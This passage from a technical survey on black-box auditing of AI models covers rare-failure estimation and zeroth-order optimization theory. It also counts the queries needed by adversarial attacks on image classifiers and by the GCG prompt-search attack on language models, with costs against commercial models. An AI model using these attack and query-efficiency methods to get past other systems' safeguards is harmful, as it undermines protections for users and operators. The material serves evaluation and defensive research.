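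Jones and colleagues suggest a way to use fewer queries without extra access to the model. Since only the ten highest scores matter, the auditor can stop sampling a prompt once its score looks unlikely to be among them. This helps when a few prompts stand out early, but not when nearly all prompts have yet to produce a failure.

### Reaching the tail in steps

An auditor can measure the degree of some failures directly from a model's output. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use such measurements to estimate rare failure rates from prompts and replies alone. Their method, RareTrap, measures two faults that waste computing power: replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly.

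RareTrap first needs prompts that it can change in small steps. It takes 200 random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a small open model, the surrogate, to turn them into a prompt of 40 tokens. Similar numbers tend to give similar prompts. The surrogate only supplies the prompts, so it doesn't have to resemble the model under test.

In subset simulation, a technique from structural engineering, the auditor sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies. The shortest of those replies sets a threshold. The auditor then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts and discards any change that makes the reply shorter than the threshold. This takes 900 more queries and produces a new set of 1,000 prompts. The auditor repeats these steps with each new set until at least a tenth of the current set shows the full failure. About one random prompt in ten reaches the first threshold,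 one in 100 reaches the second, and so on.

On Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, Eshra and colleagues lowered the target to 6,000 tokens. The successive thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens. After the three steps, 23.3% of the prompts in the set produced at least 6,000 tokens, so the estimated failure rate is 0.1³ × 0.233, or about one in 4,300. The estimate required 3,700 queries, and a random sample of that size would contain fewer than one reply that long on average.

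A rough calculation shows how many queries this saves. Each threshold rests on 100 prompts out of 1,000, so its relative error is about 9.5%. Over all the steps, the errors combine to about 17% at best, and to more in practice because prompts that descend from the same ancestor resemble each other. Random sampling would need about 140,000 queries for a 17% error, so this method reduces the number of queries by a factor of at most 38. The reduction is larger for rarer failures, because each tenfold drop in the failure rate adds only 900 queries. In principle, 5,500 queries would be enough to estimate a failure rate of one in a million, where random testing needs 3 million just to see one failure.

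Nobody has checked the method at that depth. Eshra and colleagues compared it with random sampling in four cases and found close agreement, but they claim accuracy only within the range those cases covered. Each of their 40 tests on ten open-weight models reached its target within 3,700 queries. In 16 of them, the fault was common enough that the first 200 random prompts sufficed, so the stepwise search saved no queries. With the same surrogate, the share of prompts that produced at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. For GPT-5.4 it was 1.3%, after 1,900 queries.

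These rates apply to artificial strings of tokens, not to what customers type. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the starting prompts for Sonnet 4.6. Changing the surrogate also changes the prompts, and therefore the estimated rate. For one Nemotron model, the estimated rate of overlong replies was 54.5% with its own vocabulary and 0.93% with another model's. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates to compare models on the same prompts, and say the rates do not estimate how often a failure occurs in deployment.

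The stepwise search also works only if small changes to a bad prompt can lead to a worse one. In one run with 100 random numbers per prompt instead of 200, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two rounds. The run used 5,500 queries, and Eshra and colleagues give no failure rate for it. The problem is worse with a judge who only answers "harmful" or "harmless". If all 1,000 replies are harmless, they tie and the auditor cannot choose the best 100. A judge who grades replies from 0 to 10 would break the ties, but the search would still work only if small changes to prompts that get partly harmful replies can lead to prompts that get fully harmful ones.

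### Choosing questions with a surrogate model

A surrogate model can also help an auditor choose which queries to send. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) apply this to fairness in *Audit Me If You Can*. In one test, they audit a model that scores online comments for hate speech. For comments about a given group, they measure the chance that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. The fairness gap is the difference in this chance between two groups. The auditor has about 50,000 comments with correct labels and wants to estimate the gap without sending them all to the model.

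The method starts with a small sample and trains surrogates, which are much smaller language models, to reproduce the audited model's scores. Many surrogates can match the same few scores, so the method looks for the ones with the largest and smallest fairness gaps and takes those gaps as the ends of the plausible range. It then queries the audited model on the comments where the two surrogates' scores differ most, because those answers are likely to rule out one of them. As the range narrows, its midpoint becomes the estimate.

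Hartmann and colleagues counted the queries needed to reduce the average error to 0.02, both for a hate-speech model they had deliberately biased and for GPT-4.1-mini, which guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

| Method | Hate-speech model | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample balanced across groups | 5,956 queries | 1,748 queries |
| Surrogate range, random questions | 457 queries | 512 queries |
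| Surrogate range, chosen questions | 144 queries | 340 queries |

Overall, the method reduces the number of queries 41-fold in the first case and about fivefold in the second. Most of the reduction comes from the surrogates filling in answers that the auditor didn't request, while the choice of questions adds a factor of three or less. Filling in those answers relies on the assumption that some small surrogate ranks the unseen inputs roughly as the audited model does. The deliberately biased model was of the same general type as the surrogates, which may explain why the reduction was larger there. On GPT-4.1-mini, the method did worse than random sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries, and its range contained the true gap less often. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the range as a guarantee when the surrogate and the audited model differ in design.

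The savings also depend on the precision the auditor wants. With an allowed error of 0.05, the surrogate method needed 148 queries on GPT-4.1-mini and the balanced random sample needed 212. Even an allowed error of 0.02 is not very strict here, because the true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045.

A population average like this is much easier to audit than a rare failure. The standard error of an average of pass-or-fail results is at most 0.5/√n, so 625 queries are enough to bring it to 0.02 or less, whatever the true average is. An error of 0.02 is useless for estimating a failure rate of one in a million, because guessing zero without any queries would be off by only 0.000001. The auditor needs an error smaller than the rate itself, so rarer failures require more queries.

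An auditor also learns less from ordinary answers about a rare failure than about a fairness gap. Every comment that the hate-speech model scores helps narrow the estimate of its fairness gap. But after 1,000 harmless answers, a surrogate that never fails fits the data as well as one that fails on some rare kind of prompt. Countless surrogates fail like this, each on a different kind of prompt, and the auditor can't rule them all out by testing the prompts on which they differ.

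### When the sample contains no failures of the right kind

These methods all save queries by assuming that unseen inputs continue the pattern of the seen ones. This assumption holds for the diffuse pharmacy chatbot, where all questions are equally risky. The ten highest scores are equal, so the forecast that the worst question will be no worse is correct. On the concentrated chatbot, an auditor who scores 1,000 of the 100,000 questions has a 99% chance of missing the one that always fails. The top ten scores then come from harmless questions, and the line through them does not predict the failure. A stepwise search does no better if the questions most similar to the bad one all get a safe answer, and surrogates trained on the safe answers will predict more safe answers.

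Schwarzer and Niekum found the same weakness with real prompts. They took user messages to ChatGPT that were labeled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The straight-line forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest value among 2,050 other prompts.

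This contrasts with the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too high about two times in three, probably because they generated all the prompts on a topic from one instruction, so a small sample already contained the important kinds. Real users send many more kinds of prompt. In an artificial test, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the sample only from the mildest of several kinds of attack and forecast the effect of the others. The squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

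The failure can also take a form that the auditor isn't tracking. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a method that mixes the output scores of the tested model with those of a second model and extrapolates back to the tested model alone. A commenter gives the example of insults, where the second model tends to produce "numbskull". Giving that model more weight in the mix makes "numbskull" more common but leaves "buffoon" as rare as before. The extrapolation then tracks "numbskull" and could put the rate of insults at one in a million, however often the tested model outputs "buffoon". Forecasts that track one exact harmful sentence also miss other wordings.

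An auditor can test part of the assumption by splitting the sample unevenly and checking a forecast from the smaller part against the larger part. This shows whether the line bends within the range of the sample, but it can't reveal a kind of prompt that is missing from both parts. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that test and deployment prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst scores, if the deployment is large enough. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until its highest scores fall on the line, which a black-box auditor can't do.

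The 3/p rule therefore still determines how many random prompts an auditor needs to find the kinds that matter. If a kind makes up one in 100,000 prompts, the auditor would need about 300,000 to be confident of including even one example, which would supply only one of the ten points on the line. An auditor who already suspects certain prompts, such as requests in a rare language or in code, of causing failures can write a separate set of them, make a forecast for that set and weight the result by how often such prompts occur in real use. This avoids waiting for them to turn up by chance, but it covers only the kinds that somebody has thought to include.

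## Searching with and without gradients: what optimization theory proves

If an auditor only wants to show that a model can fail, they can search for a failure instead of waiting for one to turn up in a random sample. They can change a prompt, check whether the output is closer to a failure, keep the change if it is, and repeat. This requires a failure score, a number f(x) that rises as the output for input x gets closer to the behaviour in question. The score can be the log-probability of a particular harmful reply or a judge's grade from 0 to 10. The auditor then searches for the input with the highest score.

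Theorems in optimization bound the number of evaluations such a search needs. A zeroth-order method uses only the values f(x), which are all an auditor without gradients has. A first-order method also uses gradients, which require white-box access. The theorems treat the input as d numbers that the searcher can adjust freely. A 20-token prompt with 4,096 numbers per token has d = 81,920. Text interfaces accept only whole tokens, so the theorems describe a simplified version of the real search.

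### Estimating a gradient from two values

The gradient of f at x is the list of its d slopes, one for each coordinate, and it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. An auditor who sees only values can measure each slope by moving its coordinate slightly up and then slightly down, which takes 2d values in total.

A cheaper option is to pick a random direction u, a vector of length 1, and measure the score at a small distance h on either side of x. Shamir (2015), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Bandit and Zero-Order Convex Optimization with Two-Point Feedback*, analyses a search that uses this estimate of the gradient:

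g = (d/2h) · (f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)) · u

The difference between the two values, divided by 2h, is the slope along u. Multiplying this slope by u gives a vector that points uphill along that line. The factor d makes up for the d − 1 other directions that were not measured, so the average of g over all random directions is close to the true gradient.

A linear function shows how noisy this estimate is. If f(x) = a·x, the gradient is a everywhere, and the estimate is g = d(a·u)u. The squares of the d coordinates of u add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so (a·u)² averages |a|²/d. Although g is right on average, its squared length, d²(a·u)², averages d|a|², which is d times the squared length of the true gradient. With d = 80,000, a typical estimate is about 280 times as long as the gradient and almost at right angles to it.

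Shamir proved that the mean squared size of the two-sided estimate stays proportional to d for every function with a limited slope, even one with sharp creases. Measuring on only one side of x can make the mean squared size much larger. At the tip of a cone with slope 1, it is d².

Because the estimates are so long and so often point the wrong way, the searcher has to take smaller steps, and therefore more of them. Suppose that f is concave, or dome-shaped, meaning that its surface never rises above any of its tangent planes. (Most papers minimize instead, and so assume the upside-down version, a convex function.) The search starts at distance R from the best input, the slope is never steeper than G, and each step moves x by ηg, where η sets the step size. A step changes the squared distance to the best input in two ways. It reduces it by at least 2η times the remaining gap in score, on average,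 and increases it by η²|g|², which averages about ηη·dG². Since the squared distance can't fall below zero, the average gap over T steps is at most

R²/(2ηT) + ηdG²/2.

Longer steps shrink the first term and increase the second. The best choice, η = R/(G√(dT)), gives a gap of RG√(d/T). To get within ε of the best score, the searcher needs dR²G²/ε² steps. With true gradients, the factor of d drops out, and R²G²/ε² steps are enough.

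### Why a gradient costs only a few forward passes

This comparison is meaningful because computing one gradient by backpropagation takes less computation than computing d values. A forward pass is a long chain of simple operations, and for each one, software can work out how much the result changes when one of its inputs changes. Backpropagation starts from the final score and goes back through the chain, multiplying these local slopes along each path and adding them where paths meet. It visits each operation once and has all d slopes when it reaches the inputs, so the work depends on the length of the forward pass, not on the number of inputs.

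*Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls this result the "cheap gradient principle". Computing a gradient takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function, however many inputs there are. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the constant below 6 and typically at 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 4 to 5 as common. If a gradient takes as much computation as four forward passes, an auditor can get 80,000 slopes with that amount, whereas measuring them one by one takes 160,000 evaluations. Backpropagation needs more memory, because the computer has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass or recompute them.

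The principle dates from the early 1980s. According to Nesterov's *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2011), it pushed methods that use only function values almost out of practice for several decades. Interest in these methods returned partly because many people had old software that computed a function's values, and they couldn't modify it to compute gradients. Black-box auditors are in much the same position, because they can observe a model's outputs but can't compute its gradients.

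### Proved query counts

Nesterov and Spokoiny found that random search of this kind usually needs at most d times as many steps as a standard gradient method (*Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, 2017). Nesterov's earlier paper includes a small numerical test on a function that is hard for gradient methods. At the finest accuracy tested, ordinary gradient descent took 7,654 steps and random search took about 31,000d, or about 4d times as many. Nesterov attributes the extra factor of 4 to a cautious choice of step size.

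These results show that d times as many steps are enough, but a cleverer method might need fewer. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, ruled this out for problems in which each evaluation involves a random draw, such as a random customer or a random test case. If the searcher can evaluate two inputs on the same draw, the best possible method needs about d/ε² evaluations, against 1/ε² with gradients. (Both counts set R and G to 1.)

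Their proof relies on randomness in the answers, so it left open whether a search using exact values could need fewer queries. That seemed possible because one exact value can depend on all d coordinates at once, and a searcher can combine several values to work out slopes. For methods that may make random choices, the best known lower limit on the number of exact values was the smaller of d and 1/ε², which is no higher than the limit for gradients.

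Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, closed this gap in July 2026. They consider convex functions with a limited slope on a ball of radius 1. The searcher may choose each query in light of all earlier answers, and may use randomness. To come within ε of the optimum with probability at least one half on every such function, any method needs at least on the order of

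d · min(d, 1/ε²) / log(min(d, 1/ε²))

exact values. When ε is larger than 1/√d, this comes to d/ε² apart from the logarithm, which matches Shamir's method. For smaller ε, it levels off at about d², which an older method by Protasov achieves up to logarithms. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) independently reached the d² limit for methods that make no random choices.

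### Why exact values don't remove the factor d

In their proof, Zhang and colleagues build a family of functions that are hard for every method to optimize. The version here is flipped to fit a search for the highest score. It uses k random vectors b₁, …, b_k in d dimensions, each of length about 1, with k well below d. The score of x is the smallest of the k products b₁·x, …, b_k·x, so the searcher has to raise all k products at once to get a high score.

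Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the sum s of k of them has a length of about √k. The score of an input x is the smallest of its k products with these vectors, which can't exceed their average, s·x/k. The best score is therefore about 1/√k, which the input s/√k achieves, while an input at right angles to s scores zero at best. To come close to the best score, a searcher has to find an input that points partly in the direction of s, and the searcher starts with no information about that direction.

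Each answer is the value of the smallest product, which is one number about one of the hidden vectors. The bound holds even if the searcher is also told which vector it was. Zhang and colleagues show that each answer increases the squared length of the searcher's best guess of s by at most order (log k)/d on average. The true s has a squared length of about k, so a good guess requires on the order of dk/log k answers. Setting k near 1/ε² gives the bound for larger ε.

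One gradient of the same function would reveal all d entries of the vector with the smallest product. So as few as k gradients could reveal all k vectors, which fits the 1/ε² count for first-order methods.

### The counts for a 20-token prompt

Suppose d = 80,000, R = G = 1 and ε = 0.1. The score can vary by at most 2 over a ball of radius 1, so the auditor is looking for an input whose score is within 5% of that range from the best score. A first-order method needs about 1/ε² = 100 gradient steps, equivalent to about 400 forward passes. A method that uses only score values needs about d/ε² = 8 million forward passes, ignoring constants and logarithms. At 2.4 cents each, 8 million short exchanges with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $192,000.

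The number of rounds also matters because each step in a search depends on earlier answers. Duchi and colleagues show that a searcher who makes about d measurements before each step needs only about as many steps as one with gradients. The auditor could therefore send 100 batches of 80,000 queries instead of millions of pairs in sequence, without changing the total number of queries. If each batch took eight hours, the search would take 33 days.

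These figures apply to the hardest functions that satisfy the assumptions, and a particular model's failure score may be much easier to maximize. The proof also doesn't specify the constant factor in the lower bound.

### When the factor d shrinks

A single step shows where the factor d comes from and when it gets smaller. Suppose the score has slope s along some direction and bends downward with curvature c. Moving a distance t changes the score by st − ct²/2. The best distance is t = s/c, which raises the score by s²/(2c). Along the gradient a, the slope is |a| and the curvature is at most L, where L is the largest curvature in any direction, so the best step raises the score by at least |a|²/(2L).

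Along a random direction, the squared slope averages |a|²/d, and the curvature averages the sum of all d curvatures divided by d. The factors of 1/d cancel, so the gain from a random step is roughly |a|² divided by twice the sum of the curvatures. One gradient step therefore gains about as much as (sum of curvatures)/L random steps. This ratio equals d only if the score curves equally in every direction.

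In *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*, Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023) measure effective dimension by the largest value that the sum of the curvatures reaches at any point. If the curvatures fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, 80,000 of them add up to only about 12. They point to two examples of rapid fall-off, a linear model and a three-layer neural network, both on images of handwritten digits. They also mention an attack on image classifiers that needed hundreds of steps, although the images had thousands of pixels.

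Neither example measures how a language model's score curves as its input changes, so the evidence doesn't extend to prompts. For convex functions in general, Yue and colleagues' bound still contains a term proportional to d, though this term grows more slowly than the main one as ε shrinks. Effective dimension also doesn't help on the functions in the lower-bound proof, which have sharp creases where the curvature is unbounded.

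An auditor can also save queries when the gradient is sparse, meaning that only a few of its d slopes differ from zero. Each measurement along a random direction gives one linear equation in the unknown slopes, and the auditor needs far fewer than d equations to recover a sparse gradient. Yue and colleagues cite the corresponding result from statistics, in which about s log d observations are enough when only s of the d inputs matter. For 50 important coordinates out of 80,000, that is around 560 measurements.

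An auditor may also have a good guess of the gradient, for example from an open-weight model that they can run. The quality of the guess is measured by its cosine with the true gradient, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. A step along the guess gains at least the squared cosine times |a|²/(2L). With a cosine of 0.1, the auditor needs about 100 steps for each gradient step, compared with 80,000 in the worst case for random directions. The guess has to stay good as the search moves, and a guess at right angles to the gradient gains nothing.

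Finally, the auditor can search a smaller space. RareTrap, the stepwise method from the previous section, represents each prompt with 200 numbers. With d = 200 and ε = 0.1, the count d/ε² falls from 8 million to 20,000. But the search covers only the prompts that those 200 numbers can produce, which may not include the worst prompt.

### Flat landscapes

A dome slopes up towards its peak from everywhere, so a gradient always helps somewhat. Suppose instead that the score is 0 everywhere except in one small region, where it is 1. When x + hu and x − hu both lie outside the region, f is 0 at both points, so the two-point estimate is zero. The true gradient outside the region is also zero, so auditors with and without gradient access learn only that the region is somewhere else.

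If the region an auditor is looking for takes up a share m of the input space and could be anywhere, the chance of hitting it with n test inputs is at most about nm. Finding it therefore takes on the order of 1/m queries, and 3/m random queries give a 95% chance of success. Gradients don't change this number, and computing them makes each query require more computation.

In many dimensions, m can be extremely small even for a region that seems wide. A ball half as wide as the space being searched fills 1/2^d of it, which is about one part in a million in 20 dimensions and about one part in 10^24,000 in 80,000 dimensions. *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder version of this idea in a proof. All the functions in the proof are identical outside a small ball, so a query outside it gives no information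 about which function the searcher faces.

The concentrated pharmacy chatbot, which fails on one question in 100,000, has such a landscape if similar questions all get the same score. A model with a secret trigger that works only in its exact form is an extreme case.

Sometimes the flatness comes from the feedback rather than the model. Suppose that changing one word raises the probability of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in 10,000. An auditor who can read that probability sees the hundredfold rise from two forward passes. With label-only feedback, which marks each reply only as harmful or harmless, one sample from each prompt will almost certainly show no difference. The auditor would have to sample the second prompt about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing one harmful reply. Score feedback can therefore reveal differences between prompts that label-only feedback hides,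 but not if the probability is equally low for every prompt outside the bad region.

Labels become more useful once the auditor has one failing input. If the inputs vary continuously and the labels don't change at random, the auditor can draw a line from the failing input to a harmless one and keep halving it. Twenty labels locate the boundary between failing and harmless inputs to within a millionth of the line's length. From a point on the boundary, a small step along a random direction u leads to a failure if the score rises along u and to a harmless output if it falls, so each label gives the sign of the slope along u. The auditor can average these signs to estimate the direction in which the score rises fastest. This takes only about 1.6 times as many measurements as averaging the slopes themselves to the same accuracy, although the auditor also has to find the boundary again after each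 move.

This works well when a failing example is easy to get. To make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog, an auditor can start from any photograph of a dog. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model will ever give weapon instructions may have no failing example to start from.

### What changes for language models

The failure score of a language model can have many local peaks, and a search that only moves uphill will stop at one of them. Xia and Yuan (2026), in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, note that finding the best point of such a function is generally intractable. Theorists therefore set the easier goal of finding a point where the gradient has length at most ε.

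The factor d remains even for this goal. Xia and Yuan prove that reaching it takes on the order of d/ε² exact function values, which matches the best known methods. A method that uses gradients needs on the order of 1/ε² of them. The proof uses functions with a long series of stages, each with a new hidden direction, so a method can't learn the useful directions once and reuse them for the rest of the climb.

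A search can reach such a point without finding a failure. It may have stopped on a minor peak where the output is harmless, and on a flat plain every point meets the goal from the start. The factor d therefore compares how many queries it takes to climb with and without gradients, not how many it takes to find a dangerous output.

Noise is a second difference. If the auditor samples a reply and has a judge grade it, the same prompt can get a different grade each time. The two-point estimate handles this badly because reducing h shrinks the difference between the two scores but not the noise, and dividing by 2h magnifies the noise. Duchi and colleagues show that the number of queries needed rises from d/ε² to at least d²/ε² when every value comes with its own random draw. Zhang, Wu and colleagues find that the factor d² remains even for very smooth functions with a clear single optimum. With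 fewer than about d² queries, or 6.4 billion for d = 80,000, the worst-case error barely improves. Exact output probabilities would remove this noise.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers still helps a great deal. Akhavan, Louati and Tsybakov (2026), in *Gradient-free stochastic optimization of derivatives under strong convexity*, point out that when query points are random and ignore earlier answers, the best achievable error rates depend exponentially on the dimension d. For the smooth, single-optimum problems they study, adaptive queries keep the dimension factor in the error to at most d².

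The table gives the counts for d = 80,000 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Landscape and feedback | With gradients | With values only |
|---|---|---|
| One dome, exact answers | 100 | 8 million |
| One dome, new noise in every answer | 100 | 640 billion |
| Many peaks, exact answers, stopping where the slope is at most ε | 100 | 8 million |
| Flat except for one millionth of the space | 1 million | 1 million |

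The third difference is that text changes by whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about 2 million possible single-token changes. An auditor can use a single gradient to rank them all by predicted effect. If the model represents each token as 4,096 numbers, the gradient contains 4,096 slopes for each position in the prompt. To predict the effect of a swap, the auditor subtracts the old token's numbers from the new token's, multiplies each difference by the corresponding slope, and adds the results. Doing this for all 2 million swaps takes about 8 billion multiplications, roughly as many as a model with 8 billion weights uses to process a single token.

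Because the ranking is only approximate, the auditor still tests the most promising swaps, say the top 500, with forward passes. An auditor without gradients would need 2 million queries, 4,000 times as many, to find the best swap by trying them all. Each round would cost $48,000, and the search may need hundreds of rounds.

Changing two tokens at once gives about 1.9 trillion possibilities. An auditor with gradients can also predict the effect of each of these by adding the predicted effects of the two separate changes. This method misses pairs of tokens that matter only in combination, so even an auditor with gradients has to rely on trial and error to find them.

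An auditor without gradients can also accept any swap that raises the score, not just the best one. If one swap in 100 raises it, 300 random tries will find one with 95% probability, which is fewer than the 500 tests in the example with gradients. If only one in 100,000 does, finding one with the same probability takes 300,000 tries. How much a gradient helps with text depends on how rare helpful swaps are and how well the gradient predicts which swaps they are. Optimization theory provides neither number for a real model, so auditors have to measure both by running attacks.

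## How many queries published attacks have needed

Researchers have counted the queries in such attacks since at least 2017, first on image classifiers and later on language models. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, often with a score for each possible label. The attacker makes small changes to a correctly labelled picture until the classifier gets it wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one chosen label. That is harder when there are 1,000 labels, as in ImageNet, the picture collection used for most of these counts.

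Images fit the theory better than text because each one is a list of numbers that the attacker can adjust. The classifier Inception v3 takes 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 268,203 coordinates. Measuring one full gradient from scores takes two queries per coordinate, or 536,406 queries, while an attacker with white-box access can compute it in one backward pass.

### Image classifiers

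*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that measures the slopes of 128 coordinates at a time instead of the whole gradient, adjusts those coordinates and moves on to others. On Inception v3, it searched only for coarse changes, described by 3,072 numbers and stretched to the size of the picture. Each attack measured at most 192,000 slopes, which takes about 384,000 queries, and the attacks succeeded on 88.9% of the pictures. A white-box attack succeeded on all of them, with changes about a third as large. For one picture on which the black-box attack had failed, a targeted attack that made the classifier label a bagel as a grand piano took about 3.9 million queries.

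A year later, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reported targeted attacks on the same classifier that needed a median of 11,550 queries. The method, NES, averages many estimates like the two-point one in the previous section. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) then introduced an untargeted attack called Bandits, which needed 1,117 queries on average. The attack in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needed an average of 197 queries and a median of 24.

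All these attacks use scores. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that labels alone are enough. Its Boundary Attack starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original in random steps, rejecting any that restore the correct label. On the classifier ResNet-50, it took 1.2 million forward passes to shrink the change as far as it could. Two white-box attacks reached changes of similar size with far fewer passes. DeepFool took about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, and the Carlini–Wagner attack took 16,000 of each. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) later greatly reduced the number of queries that label-only attacks need.

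| Attack | Input numbers | Feedback | Goal | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 268,203 | Scores | Any wrong label | Up to 384,000 | 88.9% |
| NES | 268,203 | Scores | Chosen label | Median 11,550 | 99.2% |
| NES | 268,203 | Label only | Chosen label | Median 2.7 million | 90% |
| Bandits | 268,203 | Scores | Any wrong label | Average 1,117 | 95.4% |
| Square Attack | 268,203 | Scores | Any wrong label | Average 197 | 99.7% |
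| Boundary Attack | 150,528 | Label only | Any wrong label | Average 1.2 million | Change about as small as white-box attacks find |
| HopSkipJump | 150,528 | Label only | Any wrong label | 1,000 | About 50%, with colour values changed by up to 6% of their range |
| DeepFool (white-box) | 150,528 | Gradients | Any wrong label | 7 forward and 37 backward passes | Smallest change of the attacks compared |

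The rows are not fully comparable because the studies allowed changes of different sizes. The averages for Bandits and Square Attack also leave out the pictures on which the attack did not succeed within its limit of 10,000 queries. Counting each of those as 10,000 queries raises the averages to about 1,500 for Bandits and 230 for Square Attack.

### Why the counts fell so far below the dimension

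An attacker doesn't need an accurate gradient. In one experiment, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry used only the sign of each gradient coordinate, which shows whether raising that colour value helps or hurts the attack. They kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the coordinates and chose the others by coin toss. A single step in the direction of these signs still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the pictures.

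This works because small changes add up. If the attacker moves every coordinate by the same small amount in the direction that helps the attack, the score changes by that amount times the sum of the slopes' sizes. If 20% of the signs are right and the rest are random, the random ones nearly cancel out across 268,203 coordinates. The step then keeps about a fifth of its full effect, which was enough for most of the pictures.

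The attacker also knows something about the gradient before sending any queries. *Prior Convictions* proves that NES is nearly optimal for estimating a completely unknown gradient, so further savings have to come from prior knowledge. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so one measurement can serve a whole tile. Successive gradients are also similar, with a cosine of about 0.9, so the attacker can reuse the last estimate. Bandits uses both facts. *Prior Convictions* found no sign that the gradients are sparse, so the savings predicted in theory for sparse gradients don't explain these results.

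Square Attack shifts the colour of a randomly placed square and keeps the change if the score improves, without estimating gradients. Image classifiers apply small filters to patches of the picture, and a uniform square disturbs these filters more than scattered pixels do. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' test on ResNet-50, the attack took 73 queries on average with uniform squares, and 401 when it changed the same number of pixels at random positions with random signs. The attack starts from a pattern of vertical stripes, which alone fooled a third classifier on at least half of the pictures, so the median there was a single query.

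The largest savings come from substitute models, which the attacker can run privately and attack with gradients. A change that fools one classifier often fools another, which researchers call transfer. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) used a substitute's gradient as a first guess and corrected it with queries to the target. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) used 20 substitutes. Its attack computes a change that fools a weighted mix of the substitutes, tries it on the target and adjusts the weights, so it searches about 20 dimensions instead of more than 100,000. The attack needed about three queries on average for over 90% success in targeted attacks, and one or two for over 99% in untargeted ones. Against Google's commercial image service, untargeted attacks succeeded 91%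 of the time with 2.9 queries on average.

Those substitutes were ready-made classifiers trained on ImageNet, like most of the targets. Transfer was much less successful when Chen and colleagues trained their own substitute, starting from 150 pictures. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, changes computed on that substitute fooled the target in 25% to 76% of untargeted attacks, depending on the method, and in 5% to 11% of targeted ones. An auditor can expect similar savings only if the substitute resembles the audited model in the relevant way, which is hard to check from outside.

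Gradients can also mislead an auditor. Some training methods cause gradient masking, in which a classifier's gradients near ordinary pictures are close to zero or point the wrong way, even though small changes to those pictures still cause errors. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that had this problem. A white-box gradient attack with 100 restarts left 36% of the pictures correctly classified, while Square Attack left 2.4%. An auditor who ran only the gradient attack would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

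### Why labels cost more than scores

Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 with three kinds of feedback. The median attack took 11,550 queries with scores for all labels, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with only the top label, which is about 230 times as many as with all the scores. At the price they quote for a commercial classifier, $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, the median attack would have cost about $22 with all the scores and $6,500 with only the top label.

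The label-only attack needs many queries because most small changes to a picture leave its label unchanged. To approximate a score, the attack adds random noise to many copies of the picture and counts how often the target label appears. A picture that keeps the label under more noise lies deeper inside the target region. The attack needs many of these estimates, each of which takes many queries.

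HopSkipJump reduced the number of queries needed by using the boundary search described in the previous section. After 1,000 queries per picture on ResNet-50, it had found wrongly labelled pictures with a median change of 5.7% of the colour range, compared with 26% for Boundary Attack. Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, needed a median of only 11 queries, roughly a hundredth as many, on the same kind of classifier with changes capped at 5%.

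Targeted attacks remained expensive with labels. *HopSkipJumpAttack* reports that they could not match white-box attacks on ImageNet within 25,000 queries.

### Searching for prompts

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published GCG, an attack on language models that adds a short string of tokens to a request. It searches for the string by using gradients to propose token swaps and forward passes to test them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) puts GCG at 500 steps of 512 queries each for a 20-token string, or 256,000 forward passes. Testing the swaps therefore takes far more computation than calculating the gradients. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 256,000 short exchanges would cost about $6,100.

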